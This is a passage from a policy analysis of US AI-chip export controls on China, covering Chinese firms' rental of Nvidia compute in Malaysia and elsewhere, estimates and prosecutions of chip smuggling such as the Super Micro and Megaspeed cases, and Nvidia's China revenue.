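In a typical arrangement, a cloud company outside China buys Nvidia servers and installs them in a data centre, often in a leased building. A Chinese customer reserves the chips, and its engineers send code and data to them over the internet. The customer can run the finished model abroad or copy it to China. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer in under 15 minutes.

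The controls encouraged ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, to rent chips rather than buy them. ByteDance needed a licence to buy Nvidia's B200 for a data centre in Malaysia, but a Malaysian or Singaporean company could buy the chip without one and rent it to ByteDance. The B200 does arithmetic about 17 times as fast as the H20, which ByteDance could buy in China. An Nvidia spokesman said the rules allowed such cloud services "by design", according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. The rules continued to allow them until the rule of November 2026.

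Reporters have identified several rentals of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200:

| User | Provider | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, in Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | 90,000 |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud company | 15,000 | 37,500 |
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | An Indonesian data centre | 2,300 | 5,800 |

The ByteDance figure comes from *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* (Tom's Hardware), and the other two come from *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026). The last column assumes 2.5 H100e per chip.

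Chinese companies would rent some computing abroad even without export controls. TikTok has hundreds of millions of users outside China, and a service runs faster from a nearby data centre. Chinese cloud companies are also expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia (Caixin, *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia*, 2026), where some of their customers are local. The controls best explain why a Chinese company would train a model abroad when most of its engineers are in China.

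### How much do they rent?

ChinaTalk estimates that in spring 2026 Chinese companies had remote access to computing power equivalent to about 1.03 million H100 chips, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range and adds the values up to show which totals are common.

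ChinaTalk's estimate starts with the clusters that providers have built for Chinese customers. The largest source of uncertainty is a ByteDance cluster that the American cloud company Oracle runs in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk then adds ranges, based on tender documents and press reports, for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in South-East Asia and for capacity in American, European and other Asian data centres. Finally, it scales up the total to allow for undiscovered rentals.

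That multiplier is the weakest part of the estimate, because it is a guess about deals with no public record. ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud providers what share of their computing served Chinese companies, and none would answer. It has even less information about the "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

A separate ChinaTalk article estimated that Chinese companies would need a total of 2.8 million H100e to train and run their models. The first article counted about 1.8 million inside China, which leaves roughly a million for rentals. The two writers did not compare figures until they had finished, but the second writer admits to a lot of guesswork and accepts that both estimates could be wrong by similar amounts.

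King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set much wider limits of 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The lower figure adds up the rentals that journalists have reported. The upper one comes from subtraction:

1. Chip companies sold about 20 million H100e worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025.
2. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services leaves about 16 million.
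3. Removing what cloud companies set aside for the leading American AI laboratories leaves about 11 million.
4. A further adjustment for smaller buyers brings the total to about 9 million.

Chinese companies could rent 9 million H100e only if almost nobody else rented any, so the upper limit mainly reflects how little cloud companies disclose. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000. This is within ChinaTalk's range, but that is weak confirmation because both estimates rely on press reports about many of the same projects. ChinaTalk's allowance for undiscovered rentals may account for much of the difference between the two estimates.

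Both figures are also already old. The world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and the largest known campus in Johor doubled in size between January and October 2026.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader objected in the comments that this delay should not matter much, and suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The point about delay is convincing, because training chips exchange data mainly with each other, inside one building, while the engineers in China only send instructions and check results. Tan also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

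### The data centres in Johor

ByteDance's partnership with Oracle made Johor the world's second-largest AI hub, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*. The largest campus that Epoch AI has identified there belongs to DayOne, a Singapore-based company that the Chinese data-centre operator GDS spun off. Builders began clearing the land in June 2023. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates the campus's growth from satellite and drone images, the cooling equipment on the site and DayOne's own statements:

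| Date | Power for computing equipment | Estimated H100e |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 50 MW | 34,000 |
| January 2026 | 240 MW | 282,000 |
| October 2026 | 473 MW | 584,000 |

Chinese companies that rent at the Johor campus get about 2.6 times as much computing from each megawatt as they would at a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. The Huawei site has about 170 megawatts of power and computing capacity equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

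Epoch AI lists the owner of the Johor campus's chips as unknown. Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025) reports that ByteDance is DayOne's largest customer and that Oracle planned to lease an entire DayOne site on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. Oracle may well own many of the chips in Nusajaya too, but neither fact proves it.

The legal ownership of ByteDance's planned Blackwell cluster is clearer. Aolani Cloud will own and operate the chips, and says its customers have no claim over them. Investors including the Singapore venture-capital firm K3 Ventures set up Aolani in late 2023, with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. It was operating about $100 million of hardware when it planned this cluster, which would cost about $2.5 billion. Tom's Hardware could not establish who was paying. If Aolani is borrowing against ByteDance's promised rent,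 it is a new legal owner of AI chips but not very independent of ByteDance.

Legal rental can also be hard to distinguish from smuggling. Bridge Data Centres, another operator in Malaysia, removed Megaspeed, a tenant suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China, according to *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* (Tom's Hardware).

The controls were not the only reason to build data centres in Johor. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and has since allowed new capacity only slowly. Land in Johor costs between a twentieth and a fiftieth as much as in Singapore, and electricity about half as much, according to 虎嗅网. Johor's data centres, including those not built for AI, had 1,110 megawatts of capacity in operation in the first half of 2026, with only 0.7% vacant.

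American companies are now responsible for much of the growth. Lee (2026), in *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows*, expects Microsoft and Google to drive Malaysia's next expansion of AI capacity, and eWeek's *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia* reports that OpenAI is also taking Nvidia chips there. These companies can buy as many chips in the United States as Nvidia will sell them, so export controls are not their reason for going to Malaysia.

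### Is this decentralisation?

The Malaysian data centres spread computing to a new location and bring in some new operators, such as DayOne and Aolani. But they still run on Nvidia's chips, and where Oracle is the cloud provider, an American company also owns the chips. Renting has therefore left Chinese companies dependent on American decisions. Tan noted in May 2026 that open cloud access gave the United States leverage, and the United States began to use that leverage six months later.

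Ownership of AI computing power has become more concentrated worldwide. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch counts chips by owner rather than user, so a chip that ByteDance rents from Oracle counts as Oracle's. Its estimates leave out smuggled chips, but adding ChinaTalk's figure for those, 452,000 H100 equivalents, to a world total of 20 million would lower the five companies' share by less than two percentage points.

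### The cloud companies' own chips

Several of these companies also design chips. Google has used its own AI processors, called TPUs, since 2015, and Amazon began offering its Inferentia chips to cloud customers in 2019. Designing a chip lets a cloud company avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin and tailor the hardware to its own work. Both programmes began before the controls on China.

Voronoi's *Ranked* gives the computing power that the five largest designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025:

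| Designer | H100e shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 66% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

These shares give a concentration index of about 4,800, equivalent to a market with roughly two equal suppliers. The index would have been about 5,200 if Nvidia had made Huawei's chips as well as its own, and about 7,700 if it had made Google's instead of Huawei's. By this measure, Google's chips reduced the world's dependence on Nvidia about seven times as much as Huawei's did.

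Google has grown quickly since then. Shipments of its TPUs, which the American company Broadcom helps develop and supplies, doubled to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. That is more than twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in the whole year. But Google may only be keeping pace with Nvidia. Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia in 2026 averages nearly 6 million H100e a quarter, so Google ships about one-third as much, as it did in late 2025.

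About three-quarters of Google's computing power comes from its own chips, called TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, while the other large cloud companies depend mainly on Nvidia. Until recently, outsiders could use TPUs only by renting them from Google, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that Anthropic planned to buy large numbers of them in 2026. OpenAI's first chip of its own has begun shipping, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

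The new designers have not done much for the diversity of manufacturing, because TSMC makes Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's.

### Do Chinese companies sell AI chips abroad?

Huawei has sold few AI chips outside China. When Epoch AI (2026) estimated who owned the world's AI chips, it assigned all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers because it had no evidence of significant foreign sales.

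In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026 as part of a national AI project, but the ministry withdrew the statement a day later. Huawei also reportedly offered a few thousand of its older 910B chips to customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand that year, but no orders were confirmed. Its planned entry into South Korea will be a better test of foreign demand for its chips.

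The lack of exports does not prove that foreigners would refuse Chinese chips. Huawei cannot meet demand at home, and Tan describes a severe shortage of Chinese AI chips for export. Foreign buyers also face a legal risk. In May 2025 the US government warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules even outside China, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology.

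### What the Gulf states have bought

The governments of the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are buying American chips through companies they back. Both governments want an industry to supplement oil, have cheap energy for data centres, and are developing their own language models, partly to serve Arabic speakers. In November 2025 the United States authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. That would give each company the equivalent of nearly 90,000 H100s, less than a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for the DayOne campus in Johor.

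These purchases create new owners outside the United States and China, but the controls have made the buyers choose between American and Chinese suppliers. Exporters have needed a licence since 2023 to send leading AI chips to the Gulf. At the end of that year, G42 said it was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its access to American technology. In this case the controls added to Nvidia's advantage over Huawei.

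In South-East Asia, private companies have bought most of the chips, while governments have mainly helped with land, electricity and permits. But approved capacity may go unused. Malaysia's national electricity company has approved 8.3 gigawatts for 59 data-centre projects, but they draw only about 1.05 gigawatts, according to 虎嗅网.

### Can distant data centres train one model?

A company with chips in several places could in principle combine them to train a single model, but the chips normally have to exchange updates to the model after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one exchange is 200 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If a training step takes 10 seconds, exchanging data after each one more than doubles the total time.

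Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, reduces this delay by letting sites train separately for many steps before combining their results. With an exchange every 500 steps, the delay in the example falls to about 0.3% of the training time. But the sites' versions of the model diverge between exchanges, so engineers have to combine them carefully to avoid a worse result.

Several groups have used related methods to train models over the ordinary internet. In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on three continents. In May 2025 it published a 32-billion-parameter model, which it had improved on scattered computers through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B followed in March 2026. Its developers trained it from scratch on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using about one-seventh as much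 computing as DeepSeek's V3 by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

Large companies can train much bigger models across sites because they have fast private networks. Google trained Gemini 2.5 in more than one data centre, and the data centres exchanged results at every training step. Google did this to use more chips than one site could hold, and it had no trouble obtaining them.

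China is also connecting distant data centres, mainly to match electricity with demand. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* explains that the country's western regions have land and renewable power, while most customers are in the east. The director of one network, which spans about 2,000 kilometres, said in December 2025 that it could reach 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That figure is not evidence that a leading Chinese laboratory has trained a large model across distant data centres.

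Joining computing sites cannot fix a national chip shortage, because it adds no chips. It would help most where a company has several clusters that are each too small for the model it wants to train. Tan points out that a company could also hide the size of a training run from regulators by renting a modest amount of computing from each of several providers and joining it together.

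## How many restricted chips are smuggled into China, and how?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought the computing power of several hundred thousand H100s into China. Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the AI computing power in the country. Prosecutors have proved much less, and most of the large cases are still allegations. The estimates depend on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected.

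### How the trade works

In a typical case, a company outside China orders servers containing Nvidia chips from a server maker or distributor and says it will use them itself. The servers then go to China, often through several intermediaries, and a reseller delivers them to the final customer. The first sale can look legal, so the supplier may not know that the servers are bound for China.

According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), some intermediaries are shell companies that buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers. Others are functioning cloud companies that order directly from server makers or chip designers and send some of the chips on to China. A cloud company has an obvious reason to buy thousands of chips, so its orders look less suspicious.

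C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched public records and identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong or mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total.

C4ADS also searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. They bought the chips through intermediary companies as part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. Fifty-six chips would fill only about seven ordinary AI servers, but the records show who the buyers were, which shipping data often do not. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and considers its totals almost certainly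 too low.

Selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, so resellers can advertise and journalists can find them. Epoch AI cites a July 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation that found more than 70 distributors and an August 2024 New York Times report that found nearly 100 shops. Many sellers had only dozens of chips, but one described an order for 2,000.

CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable, and several resellers may have been advertising the same chips.

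### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution began in March 2026, when the Justice Department charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). They are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a former general manager of its Taiwanese business; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor.

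Prosecutors accuse the three of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers through a South-East Asian company that hid the Chinese customers (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The alleged scheme began around 2024. The figure is the value of the servers the company bought, some of which may never have reached China.

Epoch AI notes that prosecutors expressly claim only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, in April and May 2025. That is about a fifth of the $2.5 billion total. But prosecutors also allege in the indictment that the intermediary could not have stored or used all the servers it bought, and that "most" of those it ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion to about 141,000 H100e, so $510 million would be about 29,000.

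Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States and defraud the country among the four counts. A plea agreement dated 12 November requires Sun to testify if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Sun's plea does not settle the case against the others or prove that the whole $2.5 billion went to China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is a fugitive. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

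On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment that added a fourth person, the Chinese citizen Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao used his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Shao is also a fugitive. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) adds that, according to the Justice Department, one of his companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems.

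### Megaspeed

Bloomberg and The New York Times have described Megaspeed as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's data centres, it could account for only about 86,000 of them. The roughly 50,000 missing chips would provide as much computing power as about 111,000 Nvidia H100s.

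This gap does not prove the chips went to China. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that chips often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data centre installs them. But AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he also said Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

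An indictment of three tech executives appears to be the first official American accusation linking Megaspeed to chip smuggling, according to Oreskovic (2026), *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. Prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, some of whom had ties to the Chinese military. Megaspeed itself is not a defendant in the case.

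C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. If Megaspeed has a Chinese parent, its suppliers have needed a licence since late 2023, even for chips that stayed in Malaysia.

### Smaller cases

Prosecutors have also brought several smaller cases, in which the evidence and the outcomes vary widely.

| Case | Chips or servers involved | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2025 | Servers worth $390 million | Three people charged with fraud |
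| Keelung, Taiwan, 2026 | 74 of 130 B300 servers allegedly entered China | Nine people indicted on 24 August |
| Hao Global, United States | 1,776 H100s, believed to have reached China | Plea deal |
| Tampa, Florida, 2025 | 400 A100s | Four people charged |
| Route through Thailand, 2026 | None supplied by Nvidia, according to the company | Three people charged |

The Taiwanese case involves one of Nvidia's most powerful chips, but in small numbers. If each server held the usual eight chips, 74 servers would provide about 1,500 H100e, roughly 1% of the total that prosecutors link to Super Micro.

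Some of the alleged intermediaries operated inside the United States. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* covers the Tampa case, in which prosecutors say the defendants used a property company as a front. EconoTimes reports that, according to prosecutors, the company never completed a property deal. In December 2025 the Justice Department also announced charges against the head of a Virginia subsidiary of a large Chinese IT group and the owner of a New York technology company.

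The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a case involving Thailand and an alleged attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no chips from the company (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*).

### Epoch AI's estimate

Every smuggled chip is diverted from the legal market abroad and then reaches a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the volume twice, once from evidence about diversion and once from evidence about resale. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, it ran a Monte Carlo simulation, as ChinaTalk did for rented chips.

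The diversion estimate has three steps:

1. The researchers listed public allegations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The list comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases provide nearly 90% of that computing power.
2. They reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China. For Super Micro they counted between half and all of the $2.5 billion, and for Megaspeed between none and all of the 50,000 missing chips. They also applied a general discount of about 20%.
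3. They divided the result by the detection rate, which is the share of smuggling that journalists or officials discover. Their central guess is 25%.

This gives a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

For the resale estimate, the researchers multiplied the number of Chinese resellers by the number of chips each sells. They assumed 38 to 150 resellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. They then allowed for chips that buyers obtain without these resellers, probably about 18% of the total. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

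Finally, the researchers combined the two estimates, giving more weight to diversion because its evidence includes specific quantities from indictments. The result was 660,000, although even an equal average of the two medians would be only 615,000. The result is higher because the researchers averaged the simulated totals instead of the medians, and a few extremely large totals in both simulations pulled the middle of the combined range upwards.

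The combined estimate also has a narrower range than either estimate alone. This is reasonable if the two methods' errors are independent, but five small cases appear on both lists and both methods rely on some of the same journalism, so the true uncertainty may be wider.

### How much depends on the detection rate?

A simplified version of the diversion calculation shows how sensitive it is. Taking the middle of Epoch AI's ranges means counting 75% of the Super Micro total, half of the Megaspeed total and all of the roughly 30,000 H100e in the other cases. With the general 20% discount, that gives

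(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000 H100e.

Dividing by three possible detection rates gives very different answers:

| Detection rate | From the discounted 153,000 H100e | From all 282,000 alleged H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 2,820,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 | 1,128,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 | 353,000 |

The discounted figures are close to Epoch AI's own range for diversion. Lowering the detection rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the estimate by eight, while the discounts only roughly halve it. Epoch AI gives the range of detection rates as 10% to 80% in its main text but 10% to 60% in a note. With 60% as the upper limit, the lowest discounted figure would be about 255,000.

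The central guess of a 25% detection rate comes partly from research on other crimes. Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling. Investigators who catch a chip smuggler can uncover earlier shipments by checking old orders, so they may eventually detect far more chips than they intercept.

But a single detection rate may not suit both large and small schemes. At a 25% detection rate, undiscovered smuggling is three times as large as discovered smuggling. Since two cases dominate the list, that would require several more schemes of similar size or a very large number of small ones. Multibillion-dollar schemes are probably easier to notice, in which case dividing their value by 25% exaggerates the total. However, investigators may know of other large schemes they have not yet disclosed, since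 a long time passed between BIS's hold on shipments to Super Micro's alleged intermediary and the public indictment.

The December 2026 indictment suggests that Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice. In April, Epoch AI thought that Megaspeed and the intermediary in the Super Micro case were different companies with different suppliers, and counted their chips separately. Prosecutors now allege that the Super Micro defendants also obtained servers for Megaspeed and its customers. Those servers may have contained some of the chips missing from Megaspeed's data centres.

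### The $1 billion of chips during the H20 ban

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that smugglers had brought more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China since April, when the United States stopped sales of the H20. The B200, which is much faster than the H20, was the most sought-after model and was widely available. One reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth. Epoch AI estimates that $1 billion worth is about 24,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to about 44,000 H100s.

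The Financial Times's $1 billion estimate and the $510 million in the Super Micro indictment may include many of the same servers. The periods overlap, and the newspaper repeatedly mentioned Super Micro's products. Its estimate also seems to reflect prices inside China, which can be 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. At that markup, $510 million of servers would sell for between $765 million and just over $1 billion. Epoch AI could not establish how much of the resale trade came from the alleged Super Micro scheme, so adding the two figures could count some servers twice.

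### Do other estimates agree?

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but considered anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand possible. ChinaTalk then projected the trade forward through 2025. Epoch AI compares the three estimates in H100e:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
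| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The totals are medians from separate simulations, so they do not equal the sum of the two years.

The three estimates' ranges all overlap, and Epoch AI's median is well within ChinaTalk's range. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's 2024 figure. Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on CNAS's and reused its assumptions about the number of resellers in 2024 and their usual sales. If CNAS misjudged the size of the resale market, the other two estimates would share part of the error. Epoch AI's diversion estimate is a more independent check, because most of its volume comes from an indictment and a Bloomberg investigation that appeared after CNAS's work.

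The totals differ partly because the estimates assume different mixes of chip models. Epoch AI's chip count through 2025 is only 23% higher than the combined CNAS and ChinaTalk count (466,000 versus 378,000), but its total in H100 equivalents is 47% higher. Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s rather than older A100s, and that the fast B200 and B300 made up about half of the 2025 total. The available evidence supports the second assumption, since the Financial Times, Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed and the Super Micro indictment all point to large numbers of these newer chips.

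The importance of smuggling also depends on how many chips China obtained in other ways. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. Epoch AI's figure of one-third covers all of China's AI computing power through 2025, after smuggled volumes had grown. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of that total at the low end of Epoch AI's range and more than half at the high end.

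### Nvidia's changing position

During 2025, Nvidia maintained that it had found no evidence that its AI chips were being diverted to China. In the first week of December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a private 11-hour interview to two House committees. He began by saying that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. By the end of the day he had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone to China, according to the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

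Huang repeated the admission in public at the Senate hearing on 3 December. When Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading people with the earlier denials, he replied that he had not lied and had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips, according to Mollman.

Huang still denies that Nvidia knowingly sold restricted chips to a smuggler. He told the committee that diversion happened somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer". He also said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating. Five days later, prosecutors unsealed their new accusations, which did not allege that Nvidia or Huang took part.

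Nvidia also argues that the US government never formally warned it about Megaspeed. The government had neither put Megaspeed on the Entity List nor sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which tells an exporter that it needs a licence for a particular customer. But Gioino reports that in May 2025, the month before Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company. Nvidia therefore knew that officials were interested in Megaspeed before it ended the sales, though perhaps not why.

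Members of Congress have asked the government similar questions. Meeks has asked why officials did not share their concerns with Nvidia, and Senator Tim Scott has asked the Commerce Department for a list of all "is informed" letters it has issued since January 2025.

### Budgets and fines

BIS enforces the controls with few resources. In mid-2025 its annual budget was $191 million, which also had to cover licensing and rule-making. The White House requested $313 million for the 2026 financial year, 64% more. CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, more than twice what BIS spent on enforcement in a year.

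A successful enforcement case can bring in more money than it costs. In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million civil penalty against Applied Materials, an American company that had illegally shipped $126 million worth of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary (Fortune, 2026). But Applied Materials is a large company with assets in the United States, so BIS could collect the fine. It would have more trouble collecting from a shell company abroad, and two of the people charged in the Super Micro case are fugitives.

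CNAS also recommended paying whistleblowers a share of the penalties, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, and requiring companies to tell BIS whenever a restricted chip changes owner. These reports would help investigators find where a chip left the legal market.

### Can a chip prove where it is?

CNAS's most technical proposal is for AI chips to verify their own location through software. One way to do this relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key that other chips cannot copy. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

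maximum distance = 200 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a chip replied to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it would have to be within 400 kilometres, so it could be in Johor but not in China. A chip in Shenzhen, more than 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply is less informative, because a network fault could also cause the delay.

The method cannot locate a chip that its owner has disconnected. CNAS therefore suggests that BIS make regular proof of location a condition of export, so that a missing reply would itself be a reason to investigate. BIS would also learn which exporter had supplied the missing chip.

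Nvidia has introduced a tracking system called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told the Senate would help detect and prevent smuggling. He did not say in his written statement how many smuggled chips the system had found. According to AP, Congress is considering two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, that would add controls on chip exports.

### Has enforcement reduced smuggling?

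There is no clear sign yet that enforcement has reduced smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled computing power rose from 159,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because the chips were faster. The estimated number of chips grew by about two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to changes in the controls that gave buyers more reason to smuggle.

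These estimates stop at the end of 2025, before the Super Micro charges and most of the other recent cases became public. Epoch AI says only that the disruption of several major operations may reduce smuggling. Prosecutions have increased, but this could be because smuggling has grown or because investigators are catching a larger share of a shrinking trade.

C4ADS found that Chinese universities and institutes were still obtaining restricted chips in the six months after Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed, though in very small numbers. The November 2026 licence rule is too recent to have affected any of these figures. It makes Malaysia and Singapore harder to use as transit points, but smugglers may switch to other countries, such as India. C4ADS also identified India as a route, and it is not among the five countries in the rule.

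## What have the controls cost chip suppliers?

Nvidia has lost most of its AI chip sales in China, but it has probably lost much less profit than those sales would have earned, because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could make. Its clearest loss is the $4.9 billion it wrote off on chips and parts meant for Chinese buyers. Suppliers that can't replace Chinese customers as easily stand to lose more. A study of earlier American controls found that affected companies lost revenue and cut jobs.

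### Nvidia's revenue from China

Nvidia's financial year ends in late January. The annual figures below come from its 2026 annual report, as copied in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, and the half-year figures come from a later Nvidia quarterly report.

| Period | Revenue from Chinese customers | Total revenue | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
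| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| Six months to July 2026 | $12.4 billion | $177.8 billion | 7% |

Nvidia's revenue from China doubled in the year to January 2025, when the company was selling the H20 chip in large numbers. China's share of Nvidia's revenue later fell, mostly because sales elsewhere grew rapidly.

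These figures classify customers by headquarters location, a method Nvidia adopted in late 2025, according to TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The method greatly affects China's reported share. Under the old method, that share was 26% in the year to January 2022, the last full year before the controls, and 13% in the year to January 2025.

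The table also understates how far Nvidia's AI chip sales inside China have fallen. In the three months to July 2026, customers based in China and Hong Kong paid Nvidia $7.9 billion. But shipments of Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H200) to China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. The other $7 billion must have come from other products, or from equipment that Chinese companies bought for use or resale abroad. Some of it could have come from the cheaper cards that may explain IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia chips in China.

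### The H20 write-down and the H200

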